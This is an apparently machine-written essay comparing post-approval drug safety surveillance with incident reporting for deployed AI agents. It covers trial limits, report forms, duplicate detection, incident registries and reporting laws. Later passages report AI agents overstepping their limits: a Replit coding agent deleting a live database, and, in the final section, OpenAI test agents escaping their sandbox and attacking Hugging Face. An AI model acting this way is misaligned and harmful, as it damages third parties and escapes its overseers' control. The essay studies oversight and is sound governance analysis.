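# Drug safety surveillance as a model for monitoring deployed AI agents

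## Why medicines are watched after approval, and how the idea reached AI

Pharmacovigilance means detecting, assessing and preventing the harms that medicines cause, especially once they are on sale. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected harms. Regulators search the reports for patterns, check those patterns in studies, and then change a medicine's instructions or take it off the market. Since 2021, researchers in medicine, and later in AI policy, have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence. Such monitoring could cover AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or an account, with little supervision of each step. Some of the harm an agent does is obvious within minutes, but some may surface months later, and delayed harm is harder for any system borrowed from medicine to handle.

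### What a trial can and cannot rule out

Before a medicine goes on sale, its maker tests it on a limited number of people in clinical trials. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) counted the people studied for each of 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 people per medicine, and 333 for medicines for rare diseases. Trials generally include no more than about 3,000 participants, according to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024).

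Suppose 3,000 people take a new medicine and none of them suffers liver failure. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that none of the 3,000 people is affected is (1 − p)^3,000. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: when no event occurs among n people, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 3/n. The medicine could therefore still cause 1,000 cases of liver failure among a million users. At the European median of 1,787 people, the limit is about 1 in 600, and at 333 people it is about 1 in 110.

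The rule of three covers only harms that the trial could have detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, advises readers who see the phrase "no serious adverse effects were seen" to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, in how many patients, and for how long. Duration is often the weak point. For medicines that people take for months or years against conditions that are not life-threatening, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) recommends 1,500 people in all, of whom 300 to 600 take the medicine for six months and 100 for a year. With only 100 people taking the medicine for a year, the rule of three means that a harm that needs a full year of use to appear could affect 3 in 100 users and still, with bad luck, not occur in the trials.

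Actual practice is hard to judge. Of the 154 medicines for long-term use in the European data (excluding those for rare diseases), 83 had at least 300 patients on record with six months of treatment and 14 had fewer. The regulator's public assessments gave no usable figure for the other 57. Bouwman and colleagues also give Picato, a gel for the skin condition actinic keratosis, as an example of what a short trial can miss. It won approval in 2012 after trials in 1,165 patients, none of whom had used it for more than three days. Later evidence linked it to a higher incidence of skin cancer, and it left the market in 2020.

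Trial patients also differ from later users. Trials tend to leave out the very old, the very young, people with several diseases, and people on other medicines. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, point out that health-conscious people and those whose earlier treatment failed may also be more likely to volunteer. Randomly assigning volunteers to treatments can keep the comparison within the trial fair, but it does not make them representative of later users. In its guidance, the FDA concludes that "some risks will become apparent only after approval".

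### Thalidomide and the first reporting systems

Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1956 as a sedative and a remedy for morning sickness, and soon sold in more than 50 countries. By 1959, according to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, German doctors were seeing babies with phocomelia, a rare malformation in which arms or legs are very short or missing. Doctors linked the malformations to the drug only in 1961. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the Australian doctor William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that year, reporting malformations in up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, compared with about 1.5% of babies ordinarily. A German doctor named Lenz voiced the same suspicion at a paediatric meeting. The drug injured an estimated 12,000 infants, and 40% of them died. The United States avoided this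 harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had withheld approval for lack of safety data.

Governments then set up places to report such observations, which McBride had lacked. Britain introduced the Yellow Card, a standard form for reporting a suspected drug harm, in 1964. The World Health Organization started an international programme with ten countries in 1968, and *WHODrug*, a history of that programme's drug dictionary, puts the membership at 165 by 2019. Thalidomide was not the only cause of reform in Britain, where officials were already debating it, and *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* notes that the new Medicines Act took effect only in 1971.

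Thalidomide's harm was relatively easy to notice. Among ten babies whose mothers took the drug, a doctor would expect 0.15 malformations at the ordinary rate and two at McBride's rate. Phocomelia is so unusual that a second case in one practice calls for an explanation. The harm also appeared within months, at birth, when the mother could still say what she had taken. Even so, detection took five years from the product's launch. The harms of other drugs were harder to detect. Heart attacks caused by the painkiller rofecoxib looked like any other heart attacks, and cancers caused by the hormone diethylstilbestrol appeared many years later, in the daughters of the women who took it.

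### The vocabulary, and the chain from report to action

Drug safety specialists distinguish between adverse events, adverse reactions and signals. An *adverse event* is any harm that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. A man who starts a new antidepressant and falls off a ladder a week later has had one. An *adverse reaction* is an adverse event that the product is known or suspected to have caused. Since 2012, the European definition has included harm from medication errors, misuse and unapproved uses, as Fornasier and colleagues explain. A *signal* is information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to justify an investigation, though many signals are never confirmed.

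*Exposure* is the amount of use that could have led to harm, measured, for example, in patient-years. The *background rate* is how often the harm occurs among people who do not use the product. *Latency* is the time from exposure until the harm appears or someone notices it.

Exposure and the background rate are both needed to work out how many cases to expect by chance. Suppose patients have taken a medicine for a total of 20,000 patient-years, and one person in 10,000 suffers a certain kind of liver failure each year without it. Two cases would be expected by chance. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, gives a probability of about 0.5% for seven or more. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends this calculation, and then repeating it with the case count multiplied by up to ten, since many cases never reach the regulator.

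The surveillance chain starts with one person, such as a nurse who sees jaundice in a patient on a new medicine and sends a *report* to the national agency. Staff there do the *coding*, replacing her words with a term from a standard medical dictionary so that reports in different wordings and languages can be counted together. Analysts run a *signal search* across the database to check whether jaundice is reported with this medicine more often than expected. If it is, specialists begin the *causality assessment*, asking whether the jaundice cleared when the patient stopped the medicine, whether it came back on restarting, and whether another drug explains it better. A *formal study* then compares users with non-users, because reports can suggest a link but can't give a reliable rate. The last step is *action*, which may be a new warning, a restriction or a withdrawal. The regulator tells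 doctors and patients and watches what happens next. Much of this depends on the nurse connecting the jaundice with the medicine. *Pharmacovigilance*, an overview of the field and of Oman's system, describes spontaneous reporting as the work of people who connect a drug with an event. People are less likely to make that connection the longer the event takes to appear.

### AI agents and two slow harms

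Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent carries out tasks. Asked to settle last month's invoices, it may open the mailbox, read the attachments, write entries into the accounting program and send payment reminders without anyone approving each step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing before release cannot cover such a system. Developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list all the possible action sequences in advance, and testing many-step behaviour costs far more than testing single answers.

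The rule of three applies directly to AI agents. An agent that completes 3,000 test tasks without a serious failure could still fail seriously as often as once in 1,000 tasks, or 1,000 times in a million. If anything, this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that a tester would recognise a failure when it happened.

Two illustrations, both invented, show how that second assumption can break.

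- **Bookkeeping.** A small company hands its accounts to an agent. From February on, the agent books equipment purchases as everyday running costs. Each entry looks plausible and the totals add up. The auditor finds the mistake at the yearly audit the following January, after the company has taken out a loan on the strength of the wrong figures.
- **Code.** A coding agent writes the part of a web shop that decides who may view an order. The code passes its tests and goes live. Seven months later an attacker discovers that changing one number in the web address brings up other customers' orders, and copies thousands of them.

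Unlike phocomelia, both harms have a substantial background rate, since human bookkeepers misfile purchases and human programmers leave holes in web shops, and nothing about either harm shows that an agent caused it. Latency runs to most of a year. The customers whose orders leaked do not know that an agent wrote the code, and the shop may have since replaced that agent with a newer version. No one is obviously placed to notice a pattern, as McBride was, because the auditor sees only one company's books and the shop's security team sees only one break-in.

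### From pharmacovigilance to "algorithmovigilance"

The idea of copying drug surveillance for AI came from hospitals. Peter Embí, a physician and informatics researcher, recalls in Healthcare Innovation's *Does Healthcare Need an Algorithmovigilance Movement?* that someone at a conference in Portland, Oregon, asked how medicine would deal with the unintended consequences of machine learning. He answered that it would need something like pharmacovigilance, "namely algorithmovigilance". He set out the term in a 2021 commentary in *JAMA Network Open*. His definition replaces drugs with algorithms in the usual definition of pharmacovigilance. It covers the scientific methods and activities for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care, and Embí (2024) repeated it to a US government advisory committee.

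Embí's immediate worry was bias, and the commentary responded to an IBM study on removing it from algorithms that predict postpartum depression, as Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021) reports. He argued that a single check before use is not enough because an algorithm's performance changes with the data, the setting and the people using it. He conceded that algorithms often have complications that drugs lack, such as how a hospital deploys them and who works with them.

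Balendran and colleagues turned the word into a scheme with five parallels.

| Part | In drug safety | Proposed for AI in healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Post-approval evaluation | Studies of more varied patients over longer periods; periodic safety reports | Repeat checks with data from later dates, other hospitals and other clinical settings; periodic updates |
| Case reporting | Patients, professionals and companies report to public databases | Anyone in contact with the system reports, giving its version, the other software involved and the sequence of events |
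| Data standards | A shared medical dictionary and message format | A shared vocabulary for data, models and performance measures |
| Causality assessment | Stopping or restarting the drug; checking other drugs; grading the case | Reproducing the error; testing which component is responsible |
| Dissemination | Leaflets and summaries that list harms by frequency and seriousness | Similar documents for staff and patients; a public database of known harms |

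AI might do better than medicine in the causality row of the table. Giving a patient a suspect drug again can injure the patient, whereas rerunning a model on stored inputs in a sealed test environment need not hurt anybody, provided that someone kept the inputs and the old version still exists. Unlike drug surveillance, the scheme has no statistical search for signals across many reports and no method for counting exposure. The lack of exposure counts undermines the last row of the table. Drug leaflets call a harm "very common" at 1 user in 10 or more and "very rare" below 1 in 10,000, and nobody can fill in such a scale without knowing how much use there was.

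Balendran and colleagues wrote about AI in healthcare and added only briefly that the ideas apply elsewhere. Their discussion paper did not test the scheme, so it offers no evidence on how many harms such a system would catch or how soon. Hospitals have been slow to build anything like it. Few tools exist for monitoring AI across a whole hospital, according to *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a design study from Embí's group at Vanderbilt University.

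Outside healthcare, AI policy papers have taken up parts of the idea. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) includes adverse event reporting among its principles for governing the most capable general-purpose models, although Carpenter and Ezell question how well the comparison with drugs holds. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) comes closest to addressing the problem of delay. It calls drug surveillance the nearest precedent for tracking harms that build up over months, such as dependence on a companion chatbot or the loss of a skill, which a one-off test before release cannot detect. However, these harms affect people who talk to an AI system, which the web shop's customers never did.

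*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) deals with agents themselves and compares them to patients, whereas Embí had compared the algorithm to the drug. It proposes following groups of agents the way epidemiologists follow groups of people, recording each agent's behaviours, such as curiosity, and estimating whether each behaviour goes with a higher or lower risk of some later event. Such a study would detect the bookkeeping error only if the follow-up lasted until the audit and the researchers saw the auditor's findings.

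## The adverse-event report: contents, coding and duplicates

In drug safety, an *individual case safety report* describes an adverse event in one patient. For example, a nurse might fill in her national agency's form after a 58-year-old man develops jaundice three weeks after starting a new medicine. A report about an AI agent would need many of the same details, plus several that no drug form includes.

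### From the ward to the database

A regulator will accept the report only if it contains an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, at least one suspect medicine and at least one adverse event. These minimum criteria come from the *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), an international standard that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has applied since March 2026. The nurse doesn't have to give the man's name, only enough detail to show that he exists. If any required element is missing, the company handling the case has to try to obtain it.

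Nobody has to prove at this stage that the medicine caused the event. An event that someone reports unprompted counts as a suspected reaction even if the reporter doesn't say whether the medicine was responsible. Another category covers incidents that may have harmed nobody, such as an overdose, a medicine that had no effect, or a medication error that never reached the patient.

The case is serious if the event kills the patient, puts him in danger of dying at the time, puts him in hospital or prolongs his stay, leaves a lasting disability, or is a birth defect. Doctors can also judge other important events to be serious, such as convulsions that don't lead to a hospital stay, or dependence on the drug. The man's jaundice might meet none of these criteria on the day the nurse writes. If his liver fails two months later, a follow-up report has to change the classification.

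A coder then translates the nurse's words into MedDRA (the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities), which arranges medical terms in five levels. "Jaundice" belongs to "Cholestasis and jaundice", which belongs to "Hepatic and hepatobiliary disorders", and so on up to one of 27 broad classes, most of them organ systems. Analysts can count cases at any level. But "Yellow skin" is a separate term among the skin disorders, and a search for "Jaundice" alone would miss a report coded that way, so analysts use ready-made sets of related terms.

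Medical devices have their own codes. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted American reports into 27 top-level categories of device problem. One category, A11, is specific to software but does not separate AI systems from ordinary programs. Neither dictionary has an obvious category for an agent that misfiles invoices for eleven months.

The coded report goes into a database, such as the FDA's FAERS, the European Union's EudraVigilance, or VigiBase, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs for the World Health Organization's programme. Agencies and companies can exchange reports without retyping them by using a common electronic format, E2B. Its current version became mandatory for EudraVigilance on 30 June 2022, according to EMA's *Electronic reporting to EudraVigilance*. EMA searches EudraVigilance for invalid cases and contacts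 the senders, according to its *Detailed guide regarding EudraVigilance data management activities*.

### One case or several?

The man's doctor may also report the jaundice, the manufacturer may forward what the hospital told it, and a journal may publish the case, so one patient can produce four reports. Seven reports against an expected two, as in the earlier liver example, would justify an investigation. But if three of the seven are duplicates, only four patients remain, and the probability of four or more by chance is 14%, which is unremarkable.

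VigiBase's maintainers look for duplicates with an algorithm called vigiMatch. It compares patient details, drugs and event descriptions, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues, 2025). Statistical matching generally gives more weight to agreement that would be unlikely by chance. Two unrelated reports agree on the patient's sex about half the time, but two unrelated events in the same year fall on the same day in only about one in 365 pairs. If true duplicates nearly always agree on both, a matching sex adds 1 point on the usual base-2 logarithmic scale and a matching date adds about 8.5. A missing date therefore removes one of the best clues that two reports are duplicates.

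Collections of AI incidents have more duplicates because they draw heavily on news coverage. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, held 3,805 reports on 815 incidents in October 2024, or nearly five per incident. Editors link each new report to its incident by hand. Two reports about a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse have different figures in their headlines, 54 workers treated in one and 24 sent to hospital in the other, so an editor has to work out that they describe the same event.

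Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, trained a language model to match new reports to known incidents. The model converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks the known incidents by similarity to the new report. On 475 test cases, it placed the right incident among its top three 98% of the time, compared with 58% for a keyword search. With titles alone, the model's figure was 77%.

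That is a good result, but identifying duplicate reports about agents would be harder. The model ranks incidents already in the database and does not decide whether a report describes a new one. If the same agent makes the same bookkeeping error at two companies, the two reports will read almost alike, and an editor who merges them will erase the repetition that a signal search is supposed to find. To keep them apart, each report has to identify the company, the run of the agent, and the dates.

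### A report form for an agent

Reports on agents need a longer form than the one Balendran and colleagues outlined for healthcare AI. The table shows a draft, filled in for the invented bookkeeping agent.

| Field | What to enter | Bookkeeping example |
|---|---|---|
| Affected party | The person or organisation harmed, whether or not they used the agent | The company, and the bank that lent to it |
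| Reporter | Name, role and contact details | The outside auditor |
| Event and outcome | What went wrong and what followed | Purchases in the wrong category; a loan based on wrong figures |
| Model version | The exact release, with its date, as well as the brand name | The release in use on 3 February, and each later one |
| Instructions | The operator's standing instructions and the user's request | "Book all invoices by Friday", plus the company's accounting rules |
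| Tools and permissions | What the agent could read, change or send, and who had to approve it | Read the mailbox, write to the accounts; no approval |
| Memory | Notes kept from earlier jobs, as they stood on the day of the act | "Laptops go under office costs" |
| Other agents | Agents that supplied input or used the output | An agent that read the scanned invoices |
| Trace | Where the stored record of inputs, tool calls and outputs is, and when it will expire | The provider's log, kept for 90 days |
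| Date of the act | First and last occurrence | 3 February to 29 December |
| Date the harm was noticed | When anyone first saw that something was wrong | 14 January |

The auditor could fill in perhaps five of these rows. She can read the wrong entries and their dates in the accounts, but she can't tell which model release made them. As with drugs, a report should therefore need only an affected party, a reporter, a suspect agent and an event to be accepted. The company that runs the agent, or the developer of the model, would have to supply the rest.

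They can supply it only if they kept it. If the log expired after 90 days, the trace of the February entries would be gone by May, eight months before the audit. Traces matter for establishing cause, but fixed deletion periods remove them in the cases where harm is slow to appear. The agent's software could write a short record at the time of each job, listing the release, tools and memory in use. This record would take up far less space than the full trace, so the company could keep it for years.

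The seriousness criteria need rewriting for agents because most describe harm to a patient's health. The new list might include injury, permanent data loss, exposure of confidential information and large financial loss, with room for judgement, as in medicine. A single misfiled laptop purchase meets none of these criteria in February, but the loan based on a year of such entries may, so whoever maintains the report must be able to upgrade it to serious.

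### Why one date is not enough

In the other invented case, the web shop, a coding agent writes the faulty access check on 10 March, an attacker copies the orders on 12 October, and the shop notices on 2 November. On a form with a single box for "date of event", the reporter will probably enter the October or November date. If the developer releases a new model every month, analysts will blame a release that came out seven or eight months after the one that wrote the code. The developer may test the October model thoroughly and find nothing wrong, while other shops go on running code that the March model wrote.

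Both dates are also needed to measure latency, and without knowing the latency, nobody can tell how long a model must go without reports before that suggests it is safe. Suppose that by November the March release has received twelve reports and the August release none. If this kind of flaw usually takes seven months to come to light, most of the August model's flaws would not have surfaced yet, so the comparison provides almost no evidence that the later model is safer.

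Dates of discovery also cluster for reasons unrelated to the agent. If auditors check the books every January, they will find a year's errors within a few weeks, and a chart of the reports by date of discovery will make it look as if the agent suddenly got worse. A chart of the same reports by the date of the agent's act would show when the errors began.

The cancers caused by diethylstilbestrol are an extreme case, because the daughters were exposed before birth. A report that gave only the date of diagnosis and the medicines the daughter herself had taken would not have shown the link. The web shop's customers were likewise harmed by a product that someone else used.

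### What counts as the product

A drug report identifies a molecule, which stays the same from year to year. Biological medicines are made in living cells and can vary a little between batches, so European authorities want reports about them to include the brand name and batch number. An agent can vary much more. Within a month, the developer may replace the model, the company using the agent may connect it to the payment system, and the agent's memory will have grown with every job. If the agent then pays a fraudulent invoice, the "product" in the report could be the model, the model with its tools, or the exact combination of model, tools and memory in use at the time.

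In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined this problem for the most capable general-purpose models. Their main question was whether a government could require approval before release, as the FDA does for drugs, but part of their argument applies directly to reporting. They point out that drug regulation has an identifiable unit, the molecule even more than the company. Thousands of patients' experiences with it are similar enough to add together. With AI, developers and others along the distribution chain can retrain a model or embed it in new software, and either change can alter its risks. A regulator who receives an incident report needs to know which other systems it applies to, and the more the systems differ, the harder this is to determine.

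They add that activity is spread over many organisations. The company that deploys a model may make decisions that affect the model's safety but lack the expertise, money and inside information to test it properly. For example, a bookkeeping firm that rents a model cannot see how the developer trained it, and the developer may not know that the firm switched off the approval step. Drug makers also work with contractors, but one sponsor prepares the file and answers to the regulator.

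The risks may also spread. Carpenter and Ezell describe "highly diffusive and contagious risk" and conclude that countries would have to coordinate their rules more closely than they do for medicines. Such risks also make reporting harder. A reporter has to identify a patient on the form, and the patient normally took the medicine and can say so. But if one agent passes a false supplier record to another, and that agent pays out money from a third company, that company may not know that any agent was involved. Medicine carries such risks too, but Carpenter and Ezell note that infectious disease specialists know at least some of the warning signs for biological products. No comparable list exists for agents that pass errors to one another.

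Carpenter and Ezell expect some of the missing conditions to develop with experience, as they did for drugs over most of a century. They warn that standardised frameworks for AI will also take considerable time and investment.

Version identifiers would solve part of the problem. If every report included the exact release and a configuration code, an investigator could find other customers with the same combination, warn them, and check whether the reports stop once the developer changes it. The web shop could look up which of its files the March model wrote.

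Exact identifiers split the evidence into small pieces, which can hide a raised error rate. Suppose an agent does 20,000 bookkeeping jobs a week, human bookkeepers make a certain serious error once in 20,000 jobs, and the agent makes it twice as often. If the developer releases a new version every week, each version will make about two errors where humans would make about one. At the human rate, chance would produce two or more errors in 26% of weeks, so no single version stands out, even if every error is discovered. Over a year, the agent would make about 104 errors against an expected 52, a gap that chance would almost never produce. But adding up the 52 versions assumes that they behave alike, which Carpenter and Ezell question.

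A sensible compromise is to nest the identifiers as MedDRA nests its terms, with model family at the top, then dated release, then individual configuration. Analysts could then count reports at each level and see where an excess appears. A digital fingerprint computed from a model's files can identify only exact copies, so someone would still have to judge which releases behave similarly enough to be grouped together.

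Memory is the hardest part to label. If two companies start using the same release on the same day, their agents will have stored different notes within a week. A label that included memory would be unique to each customer and therefore useless for counting reports. The practical solution is to leave memory out of the product's name and keep a dated copy for investigators to examine later. None of this helps if the developer changes a model without changing its name, or if the people harmed never learn that an agent was involved.

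### How complete existing records are

Reports on AI medical devices already go to MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), the FDA's database of device reports. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. The FDA had authorised about 950 AI devices by August 2024. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) present what they call the first systematic assessment of how well this reporting system works for AI. They matched the FDA's clearance files with its list of AI devices and with the reports in MAUDE, which gave 823 devices cleared from 2010 to 2023 and 943 reports.

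Of those reports, 857 described malfunctions, 84 described injuries and two described deaths. Basic information was often missing, more often than in reports on devices generally.

| Field | Missing, AI devices | Missing, devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

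The 73% figure looks too high, because the paper's own counts of blank and "no information" entries add up to 610 of 943, or 65%. The worst gap for tracking delayed harm is missing dates. Almost a third of the reports lacked the dates needed to calculate how long the problem took to appear.

Completed entries could mislead too. Both deaths involved users of a blood glucose monitor, but neither report's account of events gave a reason to blame the device. One injury report followed a heart scan analysis that wrongly cleared a patient who later had serious chest pain. The manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software. Two reports about a monitoring system that failed to send emergency alerts count only as malfunctions, although another such failure could kill someone.

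Most of the reports also come from a few products. A machine for identifying microbes and the glucose monitor account for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but the four largest product types in their table account for only 82%. These products aren't necessarily the most dangerous, because their makers may be more conscientious about reporting, and nobody knows how often customers used each device.

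The paper's most important criticism applies even to complete reports. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The program is badly wrong, but no single patient's result proves it, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. A case report describes one patient, so neither this fault nor a gradual decline in performance as the patients change would trigger one. Babic and colleagues consider the system insufficient and propose that manufacturers also report every three months on changes in training data and conditions of use. Reports of individual errors would likewise fail to reveal that an AI agent misfiles slightly more purchases than a human would.

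Recall figures also suggest that reports miss some faults. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of the AI devices the FDA cleared up to July 2023 had a reported adverse event and 5.8% were recalled. At least a few devices must therefore have been recalled with no adverse event on record.

The fullest attempt so far for agents is a catalogue of public disclosures, described in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026). The team searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records up to 5 September 2026, each with a link and a supporting quotation. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check doesn't measure whether two people would independently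 choose the same labels. The team's employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose in the paper.

The registry separates *realised harm*, which a real party suffered, from a demonstration that harm is possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live company database, which counts as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. This counts as a demonstration because no customer is known to have been harmed.

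Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system was involved and the agent itself acted, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. This share depends on how the events became public, so it is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an agent failure does damage. Realised harm occurred in 78 of the 94 records that came from attacks seen in real use or from failures without an attacker, but in only three of the 242 that came from researchers' demonstrations or from vulnerabilities reported to the vendor. If researchers published another 242 demonstrations with similar outcomes, the share would fall to about 15% without any agent becoming safer. Leaving out the largest single source, one independent security researcher's website, raises the share from 24% to 31%.

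Kumar and colleagues therefore say that the share describes the collection, not the risk of using agents. They are equally cautious about the finding that realised harm appears in 8% of the records on simple assistants and 54% of those on fully autonomous systems, because the assistant records are mostly vulnerability reports and demonstrations. The registry also has no count of the tasks that agents completed without incident.

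Test designers can use the catalogue to find what they have overlooked. The full catalogue has 92 failures that, like the bookkeeping error, involved no attacker, and 87 of them caused actual harm, whereas all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely known security test for agents, involve instructions planted by an attacker.

The registry, however, contains little of the information needed for the report form sketched above. All 487 records list the agent's access to tools as "unknown", and for 390 of them the sources contain no information on whether a safeguard worked. The yearly totals use the date of disclosure, so a mistake that an agent made in 2024 but that was disclosed in 2026 counts towards 2026.

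## Who must report, what and how quickly

In the United States, a drug manufacturer must tell the FDA about suspected harms from its medicines, while doctors, nurses and patients can report them voluntarily. Congress imposed the manufacturers' duty in 1962, according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), a Stanford University paper by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues on building a similar system for AI. US regulations give the company 15 calendar days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected, meaning that the medicine's official label doesn't list it. The company can include other cases in a periodic report. EU law allows 15 days for every serious case and 90 days for the rest.

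The deadline runs from when the company learns of the case, not from when the patient falls ill. If a nurse writes to the manufacturer in June about jaundice that began in March, the company has 15 days from receiving her letter to forward the case. The deadline limits how long a company can hold back a report, but it doesn't shorten the time before someone suspects the medicine.

Regulators ask for reports based on suspicion alone because a single case rarely proves that a medicine caused harm. Suppose 20 doctors in different towns each see one patient with liver failure after taking the same new medicine, and each puts the chance that the medicine was responsible at 30%. If their estimates are accurate, the medicine harmed about six of the 20 patients. A rule that required a report only when the medicine was more likely than not the cause would produce no reports. Under the suspicion rule,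 the regulator receives 20 reports and can compare that number with the number expected by chance, although about 14 of the reports are false alarms.

Companies and doctors would resist such a low threshold if every report counted as an admission of fault. Under US regulations, a company's report is therefore not an admission that the drug caused the harm. Health professionals who report voluntarily have some protection from civil liability, according to Gailmard and colleagues.

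### Design choices for AI

Gailmard and colleagues divide the design of a reporting system into six decisions: which events count, what a report contains, who reports, how soon, who receives the information, and what penalties or protections apply. They reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared 11 systems in health, transport and digital security to see how other fields had made these decisions.

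The paper recommends two tiers of reporting. Developers of the most advanced models would have to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and malicious behaviour that emerges in a model. Businesses that build on those models, and ordinary users, could voluntarily report anything less severe. The legislature would let an agency expand the compulsory list as it learned which events mattered. One of the paper's precedents for deadlines is European data protection law, which gives companies 72 hours to report a leak of personal data.

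One central office would receive the reports and pass each to the agency with expertise in that field. A medical device failure, for example, would go to the FDA. Researchers and the public would get anonymised data. All 11 systems in the comparison allow at least some public access.

The paper's main proposal on penalties is a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish a company that reports promptly and openly, unless it was wilfully negligent. The proposal is modelled on aviation, where NASA collects voluntary reports of mistakes and close calls for the US aviation regulator. A pilot who reports a mistake gains protection against penalties such as licence suspension.

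The two tiers suit sudden harms better than slow ones. A break-in is severe on the day it happens and belongs in the compulsory tier. The hypothetical bookkeeping agent commits no severe act on any day before the audit, so its errors fall into the voluntary tier, where reporting depends on somebody noticing them. Gailmard and colleagues list noticing such errors among the unsolved problems, since a duty to report produces no reports if people can't tell that a reportable event has occurred. They also concede that a narrow list could draw scarce staff towards speculative dangers and away from existing ones such as bias.

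### The rules in force or due

Lawmakers have so far written mostly the compulsory tier. The table compares the main laws as they stood at the end of November 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | Serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | None required |
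| EU AI Act, Article 73 (depends on high-risk rules due on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028) | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | None required |
| California SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
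| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (both from the start of 2027) | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | State authorities | Yearly overview in New York |

In the EU, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires a report once the provider has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, whereas suspicion is enough for a drug. Article 55 sets no deadline in days. But the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

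Article 73 has little practical effect yet because the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The European Commission consulted on draft guidelines for Article 73 in late 2025 but appears not to have issued a final version. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), a comparison of these laws for the Center for European Policy Analysis, notes that separate Commission guidance on general-purpose models counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but isn't binding.

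California's definition is narrower. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the definition's main elements: unauthorised access to a model's core files or a loss of control that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In the EU, fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

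No US federal law clearly requires companies to report when an agent escapes its test environment, according to Fischer and Presta. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Until Congress backs the demand with a statute, the pressure on developers to comply is mainly political. Australia is planning its own law.

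### Two breaches in 2026

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI began testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. One agent found an unknown flaw in the server that supplied software to the test environment, and used it to reach the open internet. The models then attacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August. The research organisation METR later examined the agents' behaviour.

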